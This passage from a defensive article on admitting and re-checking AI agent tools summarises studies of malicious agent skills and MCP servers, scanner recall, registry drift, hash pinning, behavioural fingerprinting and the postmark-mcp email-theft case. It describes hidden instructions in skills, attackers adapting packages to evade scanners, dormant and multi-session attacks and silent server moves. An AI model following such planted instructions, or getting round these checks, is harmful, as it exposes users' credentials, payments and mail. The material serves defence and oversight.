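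The researchers also checked for threats that the scan had missed. They read in full 140 skills drawn at random from the 5,971 that the scan had judged benign, and found no threats. From this they calculate that at most about 2.1% of the benign verdicts are wrong. That figure is a share of the benign verdicts, whereas a miss rate would be a share of the harmful skills. If 2.1% of the benign verdicts were wrong, the scan would have missed about 125 threats, compared with the 338 skills it judged suspicious or malicious.

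The two methods agreed more often about risk, meaning how much damage a skill's capabilities could do whether or not its author means harm. Both flagged 978 skills, reading alone flagged 1,653, and running alone flagged 708. They tended to find different problems. Reading found unvetted third-party components in 703 skills and running found them in one, since a single session rarely shows where a component came from. Running found effects that spread beyond the skill itself in 730 skills, while reading found them in 526.

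### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues read skills first to decide which ones to run. They collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026 and searched them for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each several times in a sandbox, with a limit of 60 seconds, and 762 showed at least one warning sign. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries have since removed all 157.

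Reading alone would have left 27 candidates for every confirmed case, and running reduced that to about five. But running may also have discarded many harmful skills. The researchers checked 413 of the 4,130 candidates that they had not confirmed, and sorted them as follows:

| What the unconfirmed candidates contained | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Dormant code that did not activate within 60 seconds | 93.2% |
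| Legitimate security tools | 4.9% |
| Attacks that need a later session to take effect | 1.9% |

The check gives good reason to think that there are more malicious skills than the 157 the study confirmed, which Liu and colleagues treat as a lower bound, but it doesn't show how many more. These shares would imply about 3,850 dormant malicious skills, roughly 25 times the confirmed number. I would not rely on that estimate, because nobody saw the dormant code do anything, and code that waits for a condition is not always malicious.

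The check also provides little evidence about what the pattern search missed. The search set aside 94,093 skills as probably harmless, and the researchers examined only a small sample of those, to build a set of harmless examples.

### Nine vulnerable servers

One small test seems to show that running tools is a far better check than reading them. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tried their audit tool on nine MCP servers that other developers had deliberately made vulnerable. The tool's static scanner detected two of them, while its sandbox, which sends hostile inputs to a server's tools and records what the operating system does, detected all nine.

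The static scanner missed seven of the nine servers because they were written in JavaScript, which it could not yet analyse. It detected the other two, which were written in Python. Static scanners can in principle read JavaScript, so the result mainly shows the need to check which languages a scanner supports, since a report with no findings may mean only that the scanner skipped the code.

The nine detections are also less specific than they sound. Five of the servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their planted flaws included outdated packages, a misleading name and hidden instructions. The sandbox recorded each server doing something risky, such as using the network, but that does not mean it identified the flaw. Huang and colleagues included no harmless servers, so the test does not measure false positives.

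### What scanners score on test collections

Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) built 141 tasks for *AgentTrap*, each with a skill installed. The skill is malicious in 91 tasks and harmless in 50. Before running any agents, they checked the skill packages with several static scanners. The best scanner from outside the project flagged 50 of the 91 malicious packages and 4 of the 50 harmless ones. Two rule-based scanners flagged 26 and 31 of the malicious packages. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, flagged none of the packages. Antivirus engines largely look for known malicious files and code, and harmful instructions in plain English contain neither.

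The researchers' own static judge, a language model with a prompt about unsafe behaviour in skills, flagged 80 of the 91 malicious packages (88%) and only 2 of the harmless ones. It did much better than the other scanners, but it had an advantage because Zhuang and colleagues wrote its prompt and also constructed 81 of the 91 malicious tasks. The result suggests that a model can recognise harmful instructions when told what to look for, but it doesn't show that the judge would catch 88% of the malicious skills on a marketplace.

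False alarms matter less here than in a monitor that checks every payment, because a team decides only once whether to admit each version of a tool. If one package in a hundred were malicious and the judge kept the same error rates, it would flag about five packages per hundred, four of them harmless. One person could read all five in about a day.

Other scanners produce far more false alarms on unfamiliar packages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, combined skills from 13 public sources and removed duplicates, leaving 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier that learns which words are typical of malicious skills. It wrongly flagged 9% of harmless skills when they split the collection at random into training and test sets, but 62% when they tested it on sources not used in training. The table compares it with three ready-made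 scanners on those unseen sources.

| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |

The word classifier catches nearly all malicious skills, but it also flags most harmless ones, so a team using it would still have to read almost every package. Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector raise few false alarms only because they flag few skills at all. SkillFortify was about twice as likely to flag a harmless skill as a malicious one.

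These figures are probably unfair to the ready-made scanners. The scanners received only each skill's main instruction text, without its scripts, and SkillSpector ran with its language model switched off. When Zhao and colleagues tested SkillSpector on whole packages with a language model, its average recall was 88%, but it also flagged about half of the harmless skills. SkillFortify, which uses no language model, reached a recall of 92% in that test but flagged 68% of the harmless skills. The two studies also used different collections of skills, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the collections and how much from the inputs.

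A team choosing a scanner should therefore test it on packages like its own, in the configuration it plans to use. The test should include many harmless packages, because the word classifier would look excellent on a test made only of attacks.

### Attackers who adapt

The malicious skills in all these collections were written before the test and stay the same however the scanner performs. But a real attacker can download a public scanner, see what it flags, and change the package before publishing it.

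*Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) tested this on 20 malicious skills that changed over several rounds. The static scanners largely failed after one or two rounds, while the paper's own method, which runs each skill on tasks chosen to probe it, still caught 19 or 20. This is a good sign for checking tools by running them, but the sample is small, and an attacker who expects a sandbox can adapt to that too. The recall figures above are best read as a scanner's performance against attackers who have not yet adapted to it.

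### What a run leaves out

A run shows only what the skill did on that occasion. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half of their skills could run system commands, but saw only about one in twelve do so. They also found a group of skills with a setup script that changes the agent's permanent configuration. No file in those skills refers to the script, so the agent never ran it in the sandbox, but a person who reads the folder can see it.

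Reading and running also gave different results for MCP servers. Tan and colleagues explored 33 servers, of which 19 had tools whose descriptions implied contact with outside services, but they saw only five of those attempt it. They saw another four attempt it although their descriptions gave no hint of it. The explorer also avoids tools whose names suggest that they create, change or delete things. This is sensible when the target is unknown, but it means the explorer would skip a payment tool.

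The result of running a tool also depends on the agent. Zhuang and colleagues ran their 91 malicious tasks with several models and agent programs. With GPT-5.4-mini in a minimal tool-calling loop, the harmful behaviour appeared in 43 tasks. With the same model and packages in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, it appeared in 64, and the agent blocked it in two more. A team that tests a skill in a simple test program may therefore see nothing wrong, then deploy it in a fuller system where the agent reaches the harmful step.

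Some of the attacks that Liu and colleagues missed store something in one session and act on it in a later one. A sandbox that starts afresh for every run can't reveal these attacks, however many times the tester repeats the run. To detect them, the tester has to keep the files and the agent's memory from the first session and start a second one with them.

### Admitting the statement skill

For the payments agent, the finance team could admit the statement skill, or any other package that it can download, in six steps.

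1. **Write down what the skill needs.** It has to read supplier statements and payment records. It doesn't need to send mail, edit supplier details or schedule payments. The team should write this before anyone opens the package, so that the findings have something to be compared with.

2. **Fetch one exact copy and look up the publisher.** The copy should include every file and every component that the skill would download later. The publisher's other packages are worth a few minutes. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills on one marketplace, and two accounts had published 88% of them.

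3. **Read all of it.** A rule-based scanner and a language model should each examine the instructions and the scripts together, after the team has checked that they support the languages in the package. A person then reads whatever they flag. A person should also read any skill that can both reach credentials and use the network, even if no scanner objects. Pandey and colleagues found this combination in 397 of their 6,309 skills, about 6%, so the extra work is modest.

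4. **Run it against a fake company.** The sandbox needs invented suppliers, planted credentials and a dummy payment service, with the same model and agent program that the team uses in production. The tester runs each task with and without the skill. The tasks should include a statement that matches the records, one that doesn't, and one with missing pages, followed by a second session that keeps the state of the first.

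5. **Decide, and allow for "don't know".** If the skill sends out a planted credential, the team rejects it. If it contacts an address that its purpose does not explain, the team holds it until somebody finds out why. If it never started, or never reached the step that compares payments, the run is inconclusive and the team should not record it as a pass.

6. **Grant only the access on the first list.** Reading and running will both miss some malicious packages. A malicious statement skill that gets through can still leak payment records if it has a network connection, but it cannot change a supplier's bank details with a login that only reads them.

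When a tool runs on another company's server, the team often has no package to download. It can read the tool descriptions, send test calls with invented data and check the answers, but it cannot see the code or record what the server does with the data. For these tools the team must rely mostly on the sixth step, and it should decide what to send assuming that the server's owner can keep it.

Whichever route a tool takes, the approval applies only to the version that the team examined.

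## How quickly tools depart from what was reviewed

To estimate how long an approval will match the running tools, a team needs to know how many servers its agent uses and what share of servers change in a given period. If that share is q and the agent uses n servers that change independently, the chance that at least one has changed by the end of the period is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The team can then set a limit on this risk, such as 50%, and work out how old a review can get before the risk exceeds it.

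The share of servers that change is harder to find than the number of servers, because a server can change its public listing, the tools it offers or how those tools behave, and researchers have measured each kind of change on a different set of servers.

### 120 copies of the registry

The official MCP registry is a public catalogue where developers can list their servers. Each record holds the server's name, a short description, and the packages or web addresses that provide it. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 copies of the registry, covering 19,099 servers, over the 89 days from April 30 to July 28, 2026. Bharti computed a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the record does, and a second hash of the description alone.

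The median rate of change was 1.47% of records per day. Bharti also followed fixed groups of servers from a starting date and counted how many had changed at least once:

| Days since the start | Any part of the record, measured | Any part of the record, predicted from the daily rate | Description text, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.9% | 35.8% | 3.3% |
| 60 | 16.3% | 58.7% | 5.5% |
| 89 | 19.1% | 73.1% | 6.9% |

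The 30-day figure for the whole record is fairly reliable, because three groups whose 30-day periods did not overlap gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day figure is less reliable, because it comes from nine overlapping groups that all started when the registry was much smaller.

The predicted column comes from compounding the daily rate. If 1.47% of records change each day, 98.53% do not, so about 64% (0.9853^30) are unchanged after 30 days. This assumes that each day's changes fall on servers at random, whether or not they have changed before. But a registry of 100 servers would also have a daily rate of 1% if one server published an update every day and the other 99 never did. Compounding would then predict that 26% of servers had changed after 30 days, when only 1% had.

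The real registry is a milder version of this. Among the 18,748 servers that Bharti could follow for long enough, 75% never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. All 15,805 changes came from 4,652 servers.

The daily rate is still useful for planning work if a team intends to inspect every change, since a server that changes 30 times requires 30 inspections. The measured share counts that server once, so it is the figure a team needs when checking whether last month's review still fits.

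Servers also change less often as they age. Bharti followed one group of servers from the week they joined the registry and counted 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in their first week and 6.9 in their tenth. A newly listed server therefore needs another review sooner than an old one.

### Re-checking the servers that change most

If 5% of servers make 61% of the changes, it seems sensible to re-check only those servers. Bharti tested this by ranking servers on their changes during the first 44 or 60 days, then checking how many of the servers that changed later were in the top 5%.

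Among servers that existed when Bharti drew up the list, it included 26% to 29% of those whose records later changed in any way, but only about 20% of those whose description text changed. It included none of the servers that joined the registry afterwards, which made up about half of the servers whose descriptions changed. The list therefore included about 10% of all servers whose descriptions changed.

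Past changes predict future ones. A server that changed its description in the first half of the study had a 13.8% chance of changing it again in the second half, compared with 2.8% for the others. But few servers have a history of changes. After 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their description, and a list of 5% of servers has room for 609. The list therefore included nearly every server with a recorded change, and a longer one would have filled its extra places almost at random.

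Bharti recommends comparing each description's hash with that of the reviewed version and reviewing the description again if they differ. By the end of the study, this meant reviewing about 39 descriptions a day across the whole registry. A periodic check of every entry would cover new ones. Ranking is hardly a problem for the payments agent, because a script can compare 20 records every morning.

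A review can also be out of date on the day it is written. Bharti runs a commercial scanner that assesses registry descriptions, and found that 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts referred to text that was no longer published. In 379 of those cases, the scanner had used an old copy of the registry, and the publisher had already replaced the text. Bharti has not released the data behind these counts. For a finance team, this means that a review's age runs from the date of the copy the reviewer read, which may be weeks before the signature.

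All of these rates describe entries in a catalogue. The registry limits each description to 100 characters, so it is a short summary for people browsing, and the registry does not hold the tool descriptions and input schemas that the model reads. A server could therefore have replaced all its tools and still be among the 75% whose entries never changed.

### What servers advertise from one version to the next

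The registry also keeps earlier versions of each record, so a researcher can compare them without having saved daily copies. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the version histories of all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026. Of these, 8,900 had more than one published version, and 51.1% of those 8,900 showed a change in description, packages or web addresses at some point.

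Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or the destination changes. By this definition, 40.6% of the multi-version servers changed silently. Most of these cases are less alarming than the word "silent" sounds. Every rewritten description counts as a silent change, and about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had rewritten a description. Many of those edits may have only improved the wording.

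A change of host is more serious. Kraishan found that 370 servers, or 4.2%, had kept their names but moved their web addresses to a different host. MCP does not notify software that already uses the server of the change. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the agent's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover. If the payments agent's supplier lookup moved, the company's queries would go to a different host under the same name.

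Such moves seem to be rare in any one month. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, took a random sample of 1,000 remote servers from the registry on October 24 and compared their listings with the versions current on November 24. The same address was still listed for 984 servers, six had a different address, one no longer had a usable address, and nine had left the registry. One of the six new addresses differed only in an added parameter.

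Among the servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, and three quarters first changed within a week. This is probably because publishers correct a new listing as soon as they see it. A team that can wait a week before reviewing a newly listed server would avoid many of these early changes.

None of the 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. The registry therefore keeps a history of the blurb but not of the tools the agent uses.

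### Does drift go with poor security?

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for seven kinds of weakness in code and one in tool descriptions. Servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so if 10% of the stable servers had a serious finding, about 25% of the drifting servers would.

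Kraishan suggests that careless development leads to both drift and the weaknesses, so drift need not cause them. Code size may also matter, since larger code bases had more findings and the comparison does not adjust for size. A rewritten description is at most an easily obtained hint about which server to inspect first.

Many of the findings are wrong. Kraishan labelled 294 of them by hand, 42 from each of seven kinds, and judged 56% to be real. The scanner found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, so there were none to label.

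| What the scanner looked for | Precision | Servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Components with no fixed version | 93% | 425 |
| A caller's access token passed on to another service | 79% | 98 |
| Network access without authentication | 71% | 1,373 |
| Unchecked requests to outside addresses | 71% | 191 |
| Carelessly stored secrets | 38% | 99 |
| Broader access than the task needs | 24% | 127 |
| Input that can run as a system command | 17% | 152 |

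The scanner matches patterns in text, which explains most of the spread. It can find a missing version number on a single line, but it cannot trace an input through the program to check whether that input is ever run as a system command. A team could therefore let the scanner reject a package for a missing version number but not for possible command injection.

The overall precision of 56% gives each kind of weakness equal weight, although the scanner reported some far more often than others. Precision would be about 68% if each kind were weighted by the number of servers flagged. One person did all the labelling and counted every undecidable case as a false alarm, so the true precision may be somewhat higher. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that 7.6% of the scanned servers have a serious weakness, down from the 11.1% the scanner reported.

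### The tools themselves

Tracking how tools change requires running each release of a server and requesting its tool list. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 9,273 versions of 515 servers distributed through npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools that a server started with and withdrawn another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%.

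This figure and Bharti's 11.9% are very different but compatible, because the two studies measured different things. Bharti measured changes over 30 days across every server in the registry, including the large majority that never change. Liu and colleagues measured changes in each package from its first version to its latest, an average of 18 versions, whereas many servers in the registry have published only one. They also counted tools, while Bharti counted listings.

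Kraishan's 51.1% is high for a similar reason. It leaves out every server with a single version. If those servers count as unchanged, the share falls to 21% of the whole registry. This roughly agrees with Bharti's registry study, in which 25% of servers changed at least once in 89 days.

In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) looked more closely at input schemas. They ran 604 releases of 39 server packages and compared each release with the next one in their sample. Across 565 comparisons, they found 1,197 changed schemas and 907 new tools. The official reference servers averaged about 0.25 changed schemas per comparison, while popular servers from other developers averaged nearly five. Ameur and colleagues chose their packages mostly by popularity and say that their results are not a rate for all servers. But these packages may be more relevant to a team whose agent depends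 on popular third-party servers.

One of the changes was in Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. Version 0.1.34 accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also accepted the name of a shell, the program that interprets the command, so the agent could now choose which shell to use. A developer would consider the update compatible because every old call still worked, but a rule written to block dangerous commands in one shell may not block them in another.

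A tool can also change its behaviour while the call stays the same. For example, GitHub's MCP server lets an agent create a repository by giving only its name. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that version 1.3 made the new repository public and version 1.4 made it private. A team that tested version 1.4 and then went back to 1.3 to avoid an unrelated bug would start publishing its code. The paper also reports that version 0.22.2 of the database server DBHub let a call change the database in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call, and that the tool's schema did not show this difference.

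An unchanged version number does not guarantee that a tool still behaves as it did when it was reviewed. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 7 of 59 tools changed their answers over eleven weeks while their recorded versions stayed the same.

Servers can also stop working. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 remote servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for three months, and the share that responded properly fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. In the sample of 1,000 that Wang and colleagues drew from the official registry, 626 gave a readable response in October, and 86 of those no longer did in November. The registry still listed the same address for 78 of the 86, so checking it for changes would have missed most of these failures.

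### What changed tools do to an agent

A change to a tool can worsen an agent's work even if nobody intends harm and nothing breaks. Liu and colleagues measured this with 201 tasks on 123 servers. A language model edited the servers' code in the ways human developers had edited their own servers, such as adding a tool, adding an optional argument or rewriting a description. Agents attempted the same tasks with the original tools, after three rounds of edits, and after five. Another language model scored how well they completed each task, from 1 to 10.

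| Model | Original tools | After three rounds | After five rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |

The models did not pass invalid arguments or choose tools poorly much more often, but their planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by about a third. Adding tools lowered scores the most, by almost a full point on average. Rewriting tool descriptions lowered them by 0.8, and removing a tool made little difference.

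In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, it searched for tickets by city name and got every train between the two cities. The edited search tool still accepted city names, but its description had a note that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched between one pair of stations, and missed the other trains. Its score fell from full marks to 5.

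The payments agent could fail in the same way. If a new description suggested finding suppliers by tax number, the agent might start reporting that suppliers without one did not exist. A reviewer who compared the old and new descriptions might well consider the edit an improvement.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks for the original tools and checked that agents could complete them with those tools, which gives the original version an advantage. They also tested 86 tasks on real older versions of the servers, and GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on those than on the current ones. But that test measures a change to older versions rather than newer ones, and an older version may lack a feature that the task needs. The 14% also can't be converted into a loss per month, because no one knows how many months of ordinary development five rounds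 of edits represent.

Giving GPT-5.4 a memory of earlier work avoided some of the loss, raising its score on the most heavily edited tools from 6.24 to 6.71. Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped less, which suggests that some models handle edited tools better than others, and newer models may do better still.

### When the payments agent's review runs out

The payments agent depends on 20 servers. Suppose that they change independently and at the rates that Bharti measured. The formula then gives these results:

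| What may have changed | Time since review | Share of servers changed (q) | Chance that at least one of 20 has changed | Expected number changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of the registry record | 1 day | 1.47% | 26% | 0.3 |
| Any part of the registry record | 30 days | 11.9% | 92% | 2.4 |
| Registry description text | 30 days | 3.3% | 49% | 0.7 |

For the first row, the chance that a given record stays the same for a day is 0.9853. The chance that all 20 records stay the same is 0.9853^20, or about 0.74, which leaves a 26% chance that at least one has changed.

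This multiplication is valid because it runs across 20 different servers, which are assumed to be independent. The earlier compounding failed because it multiplied across days for the same server, and a server that changed yesterday is much more likely than average to change today. The second row therefore starts from the measured 30-day share. Compounding the daily rate over 30 days would have put the chance at almost 100% and the expected number of changed records at seven.

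The formula also gives the age at which there is a 50% chance that at least one server has changed. With 20 servers, that happens when 3.4% of servers have changed. Description text reaches this level after about a month, and the record as a whole reaches it in between two and nine days. Using the daily rate gives a little over two days, but that rate overestimates change. Spreading the 11.9% evenly over the month gives almost nine days, which is probably too long because a group's first changes come faster than its later ones.

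Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions. Ten publishers made 17.7% of the changes that Bharti recorded, and a publisher with several servers may well update them together. If the 20 servers were ten pairs, with both servers in a pair changing at the same time, the chance of at least one change within 30 days would fall from 92% to 72%. The expected number of changed records would stay at 2.4, but the changes would come in pairs. Failures also cluster. In the sample by Wang and colleagues, 86 servers stopped giving a readable response, and 46 of them were on a single host.

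Because a few servers make most of the changes (the heavy tail), how quickly a team's review goes out of date depends on which servers it uses. If many teams each picked 20 servers at random, about 92% of the teams would see a change within 30 days, however unevenly the changes were distributed. But a team with one server that publishes every day will have an outdated review by the next day, while a team whose 20 servers all rarely change may see the same records for months.

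Instead of using the registry average, the team can check when each of its 20 servers published new versions over the past six months and count how often 30 days passed without a new version from any of them. This takes an afternoon and accounts for both shared publishers and unusually busy servers. It is likely to show fewer 30-day periods without a new version than the registry average suggests, because half of the servers Kraishan scanned had no more than one GitHub star, and a company is more likely to depend on actively developed servers.

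Both calculations miss changes that leave no public trace, such as new code behind an unchanged address. They also count some harmless changes, such as a spelling correction in a description. The 92% could therefore be higher or lower than the actual chance that something important has changed.

After a month, at least one of the 20 records is likely to differ from the version the team reviewed, but probably only two or three will. The team can review those again in a morning if it kept a copy of what it approved and can tell which records changed.

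## Tying an approval to the configuration it covered

The finance team can make an approval lapse automatically when the approved tool changes. It stores a hash of the tool's details with the approval and blocks the tool if its current hash differs, a practice known as pinning. The team has to build this check itself, in the agent's software or in a gateway in front of it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the Model Context Protocol, notes that the protocol doesn't require servers to prove their identity or show that their content is unchanged. An agent's software trusts a server because of its web address or location on disk.

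### From approval to mismatch

1. Collect everything the approval depends on. For each tool, this means the name, description, input schema, version, address and permissions. For a downloaded package, it also means the files and the exact version of every component they load.
2. Put the details into a standard form. A server may send the same fields in a different order tomorrow, which would change the hash for no good reason, so the software sorts the fields and evens out the spacing between them. It should leave the wording of descriptions alone, because the model reads every character.
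3. Hash each field separately, then hash the whole record. The overall hash shows whether anything changed, and the separate ones show where.
4. Store the hashes with the approval, along with the original text, the date and the reviewer's name. Neither the agent nor the tool's owner should be able to edit this record.
5. Compare the hashes whenever the software fetches a list of tools, and again before each call. The second comparison takes almost no time and catches a list that changed during a session.
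6. If the hashes differ, stop the tool and send the difference to a person.

The components in the first step are easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues, who built the tool-checking system ProbeID, reinstalled several servers at the exact versions they had recorded, and three tools began to answer differently. The servers' development kit accepted a wide range of versions of another library, and the reinstallation had probably fetched a newer one. Only error messages changed in this case, but pinning only the server's own version would not have caught a harmful change in the library either.

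The fifth step used to be simpler because an agent's software began each connection with a handshake, which was a natural time to make the comparison. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed the handshake, and the software now declares its capabilities with every request. Wang and colleagues note in their study of remote servers that a server can return different tools depending on what the software declares. A reviewer who fetches the list with a different program may therefore approve a different list from the one the agent receives.

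The team's options after a mismatch depend on where the tool runs. If it is a downloaded package, the team can quarantine the new version and keep using the old one. If it runs on another company's server, the old version may no longer exist, in which case the team must either stop using the tool or use a version it hasn't reviewed. It is better to decide what to do for each tool in advance. For instance, the team could plan for a person to make urgent payments by hand if the payment scheduler stops.

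### One added parameter

Suppose the company that runs the payment scheduler releases an update. The details, including the shortened hashes, are invented.

| | Approved | Now offered |
|---|---|---|
| Name | schedule_payment | schedule_payment |
| Description | Schedules a payment to a supplier | Schedules a payment to a supplier |
| Inputs | supplier, account, amount, date | supplier, account, amount, date, repeat_months (optional) |
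| Version | 2.3.0 | 2.4.0 |
| Address and permissions | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hash of the inputs | 5b1e… | c07a… |

Every old call still works, as it did when Desktop Commander added a choice of shell. But when a supplier sends an invoice for €9,000 a month for a year, the agent sets repeat_months to 12. The workflow's amount check compares €9,000 with the €10,000 limit and allows the payment, which commits the company to €108,000 without anyone's approval. The model has followed the invoice correctly, and the arrows in the workflow haven't changed.

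The hash comparison stops the scheduler before this can happen, but it shows only that the inputs differ. Somebody still has to notice that the approval limit applies to a single payment, so the reviewer should check whether the new input lets the agent get around any of the rules that mention the tool.

In the meantime, the team could keep showing the model the approved definition and reject any call with an input that definition doesn't include. The scheduler would then make single payments as before. This assumes the new code handles old calls the same way, which the hash can't show.

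### Checking a tool by its answers

The hash will still match if the owner of a remote tool, such as the supplier lookup, replaces only the code or data behind it. Chen and colleagues designed ProbeID for this problem.

When the team approves a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 valid test calls from the tool's input schema and records the responses, leaving out details that change with every call, such as timestamps. Later it repeats some or all of the calls and scores each new response from 0 (identical to the recorded one) to 1 (completely different).

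Some tools never give quite the same answer twice, so each tool needs its own threshold. The software repeats the test calls at approval and takes the average difference between the runs, s, as the tool's normal variation. In a later check with m test calls, the tool passes if its average difference from the record is no more than

s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here δ is the error rate the team will tolerate, which Chen and colleagues set at 5%. The second term allows for luck in the choice of test calls. It is 0.24 for 32 calls and 0.06 for 512. For a single call it is 1.36. No difference can exceed 1, so a tool with only one test call always passes.

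The formula also explains why small changes pass. If a normally consistent tool starts giving wrong answers to one input in twenty, the average difference is at most about 0.05, which is below the allowance even with 512 calls. When Chen and colleagues simulated changes of this size, 14 of 22 tools passed.

Chen and colleagues report that ProbeID picked the genuine tool in 95.6% of 450 cases. Each case had nine tools with identical descriptions, eight of which had been altered. Methods that read only the descriptions were right about one time in nine. In all 20 of ProbeID's failures, an altered tool gave the genuine answer to every test call. The test somewhat favours ProbeID, because Chen and colleagues left out tools if none of the altered copies behaved differently on the test calls. Checking whether the answers were identical worked as well as ProbeID's more elaborate scoring.

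A team with a pinned tool instead needs to know whether that one tool has changed. A second experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to this question. They replaced four servers with altered versions and had an agent use them for 16 tasks. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it. ProbeID raised no false alarms when the servers were genuine.

The remaining wrong values came from two tools. One calculates with stored tables of numbers, but the test calls referred to tables that did not exist, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error. The benchmark scored every task as a success even when the agent had received wrong values, so the finance team can't rely on a drop in completed tasks to detect them.

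ProbeID made 126,428 test calls during a run in which the agent made 1,323 calls. Checking for identical answers, with at most 32 test calls per check, used 8,412 test calls and left 8 tasks with wrong values. This method did at least as well here with fewer test calls, but it would do worse on tools whose answers vary.

### What changed on real servers

In their eleven-week study of real tools, Chen and colleagues repeated the same calls to 16 published servers. After 24 hours, 12 of the 59 tools gave answers that differed from the recorded ones. Two of these differences came from measurement faults, six were within the tool's normal variation, and four were real changes.

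Three of the four were weather tools, which changed because the weather had changed. The fourth recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. The researchers traced its change to the service behind it but did not find the cause. Its difference from the record grew from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days. None of the changes looked malicious.

The seven tools that had changed by the eleventh week included the three affected by the reinstallation. Chen and colleagues then applied a check with at most 32 test calls to the saved answers, and it rejected only three of the seven. Three of the others had a single recorded test call, and the fourth tool's answers varied so much that it could not fail the check. This result is less encouraging than 95.6%, but it is probably a better guide to what a team would get from automatically generated test calls.

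The finance team could improve on them by writing its own. For the supplier lookup, it could create a few dummy suppliers whose details never change and ask about them every morning. Real suppliers would cause false alarms whenever one of them moved offices. The payment scheduler is harder to test, because a call to the live service would make a real payment. The team would have to use the provider's test environment, if there is one, and that environment might not run the same code as the live service.

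Comparing answers also can't reveal anything that a tool does without reporting it.

### The mail package that changed in version 1.0.16

Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, a counterfeit Postmark package, began copying its users' emails to an outside server. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the malicious version, a developer had copied the genuine code from Postmark's public repository and published it on npm under the same name. The only change in version 1.0.16 was one added line that blind-copied every message to an address at giftshop.club.

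ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17, 2025. Koi published its findings eight days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying, but copies already installed kept forwarding users' email.

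The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi, which sells a product that detects such changes, reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were affected. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total, just over one week's worth at Koi's rate. That total is hard to reconcile with Koi's description of a tool that developers relied on every day.

The checks described so far would have given very different results:

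| Check | Result for version 1.0.16 |
|---|---|
| Looking up the publisher before the first approval | Caught, along with every earlier version, if the team had asked Postmark |
| Reading version 1.0.15 | Missed, because the harmful line did not exist yet |
| Pinning the exact version or hashing the package files | Caught as a change |
| Hashing the tool's description and input schema | Missed, because neither changed |
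| Comparing answers to test calls | Probably missed, because the mail still went out as usual |
| Running the new version with a dummy mail server | Caught, because the extra recipient would appear there |
| Inspecting the agent's tool calls | Missed, because the tool added the recipient after receiving the call |

The first row depends on somebody asking who published the package. Postmark said afterwards it had never published its MCP server on npm, but the package carried Postmark's name and worked, so a busy developer could easily have assumed it was official.

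A version pin would have kept 1.0.16 out until a person looked at it. Anyone comparing it with 1.0.15 would have easily spotted the change, a single new line containing an unfamiliar email address. But a team that accepts mismatches without reviewing them would have installed the malicious version anyway.

Pinning can also keep a bad version in place. If the team had first approved version 1.0.16, the hash would have matched every day, even after the package disappeared from npm. An approval therefore has to lapse when new information emerges about a version, even if the version hasn't changed. Each morning, a script can look up every pinned version in a vulnerability database such as OSV, which listed postmark-mcp the day after Koi's report. The script would also show when a pin is blocking a security fix.

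### Permissions that users widen

Some drift starts inside the company, when people get tired of repeatedly approving the same action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user before it runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), but users can write allow-rules that skip the question.

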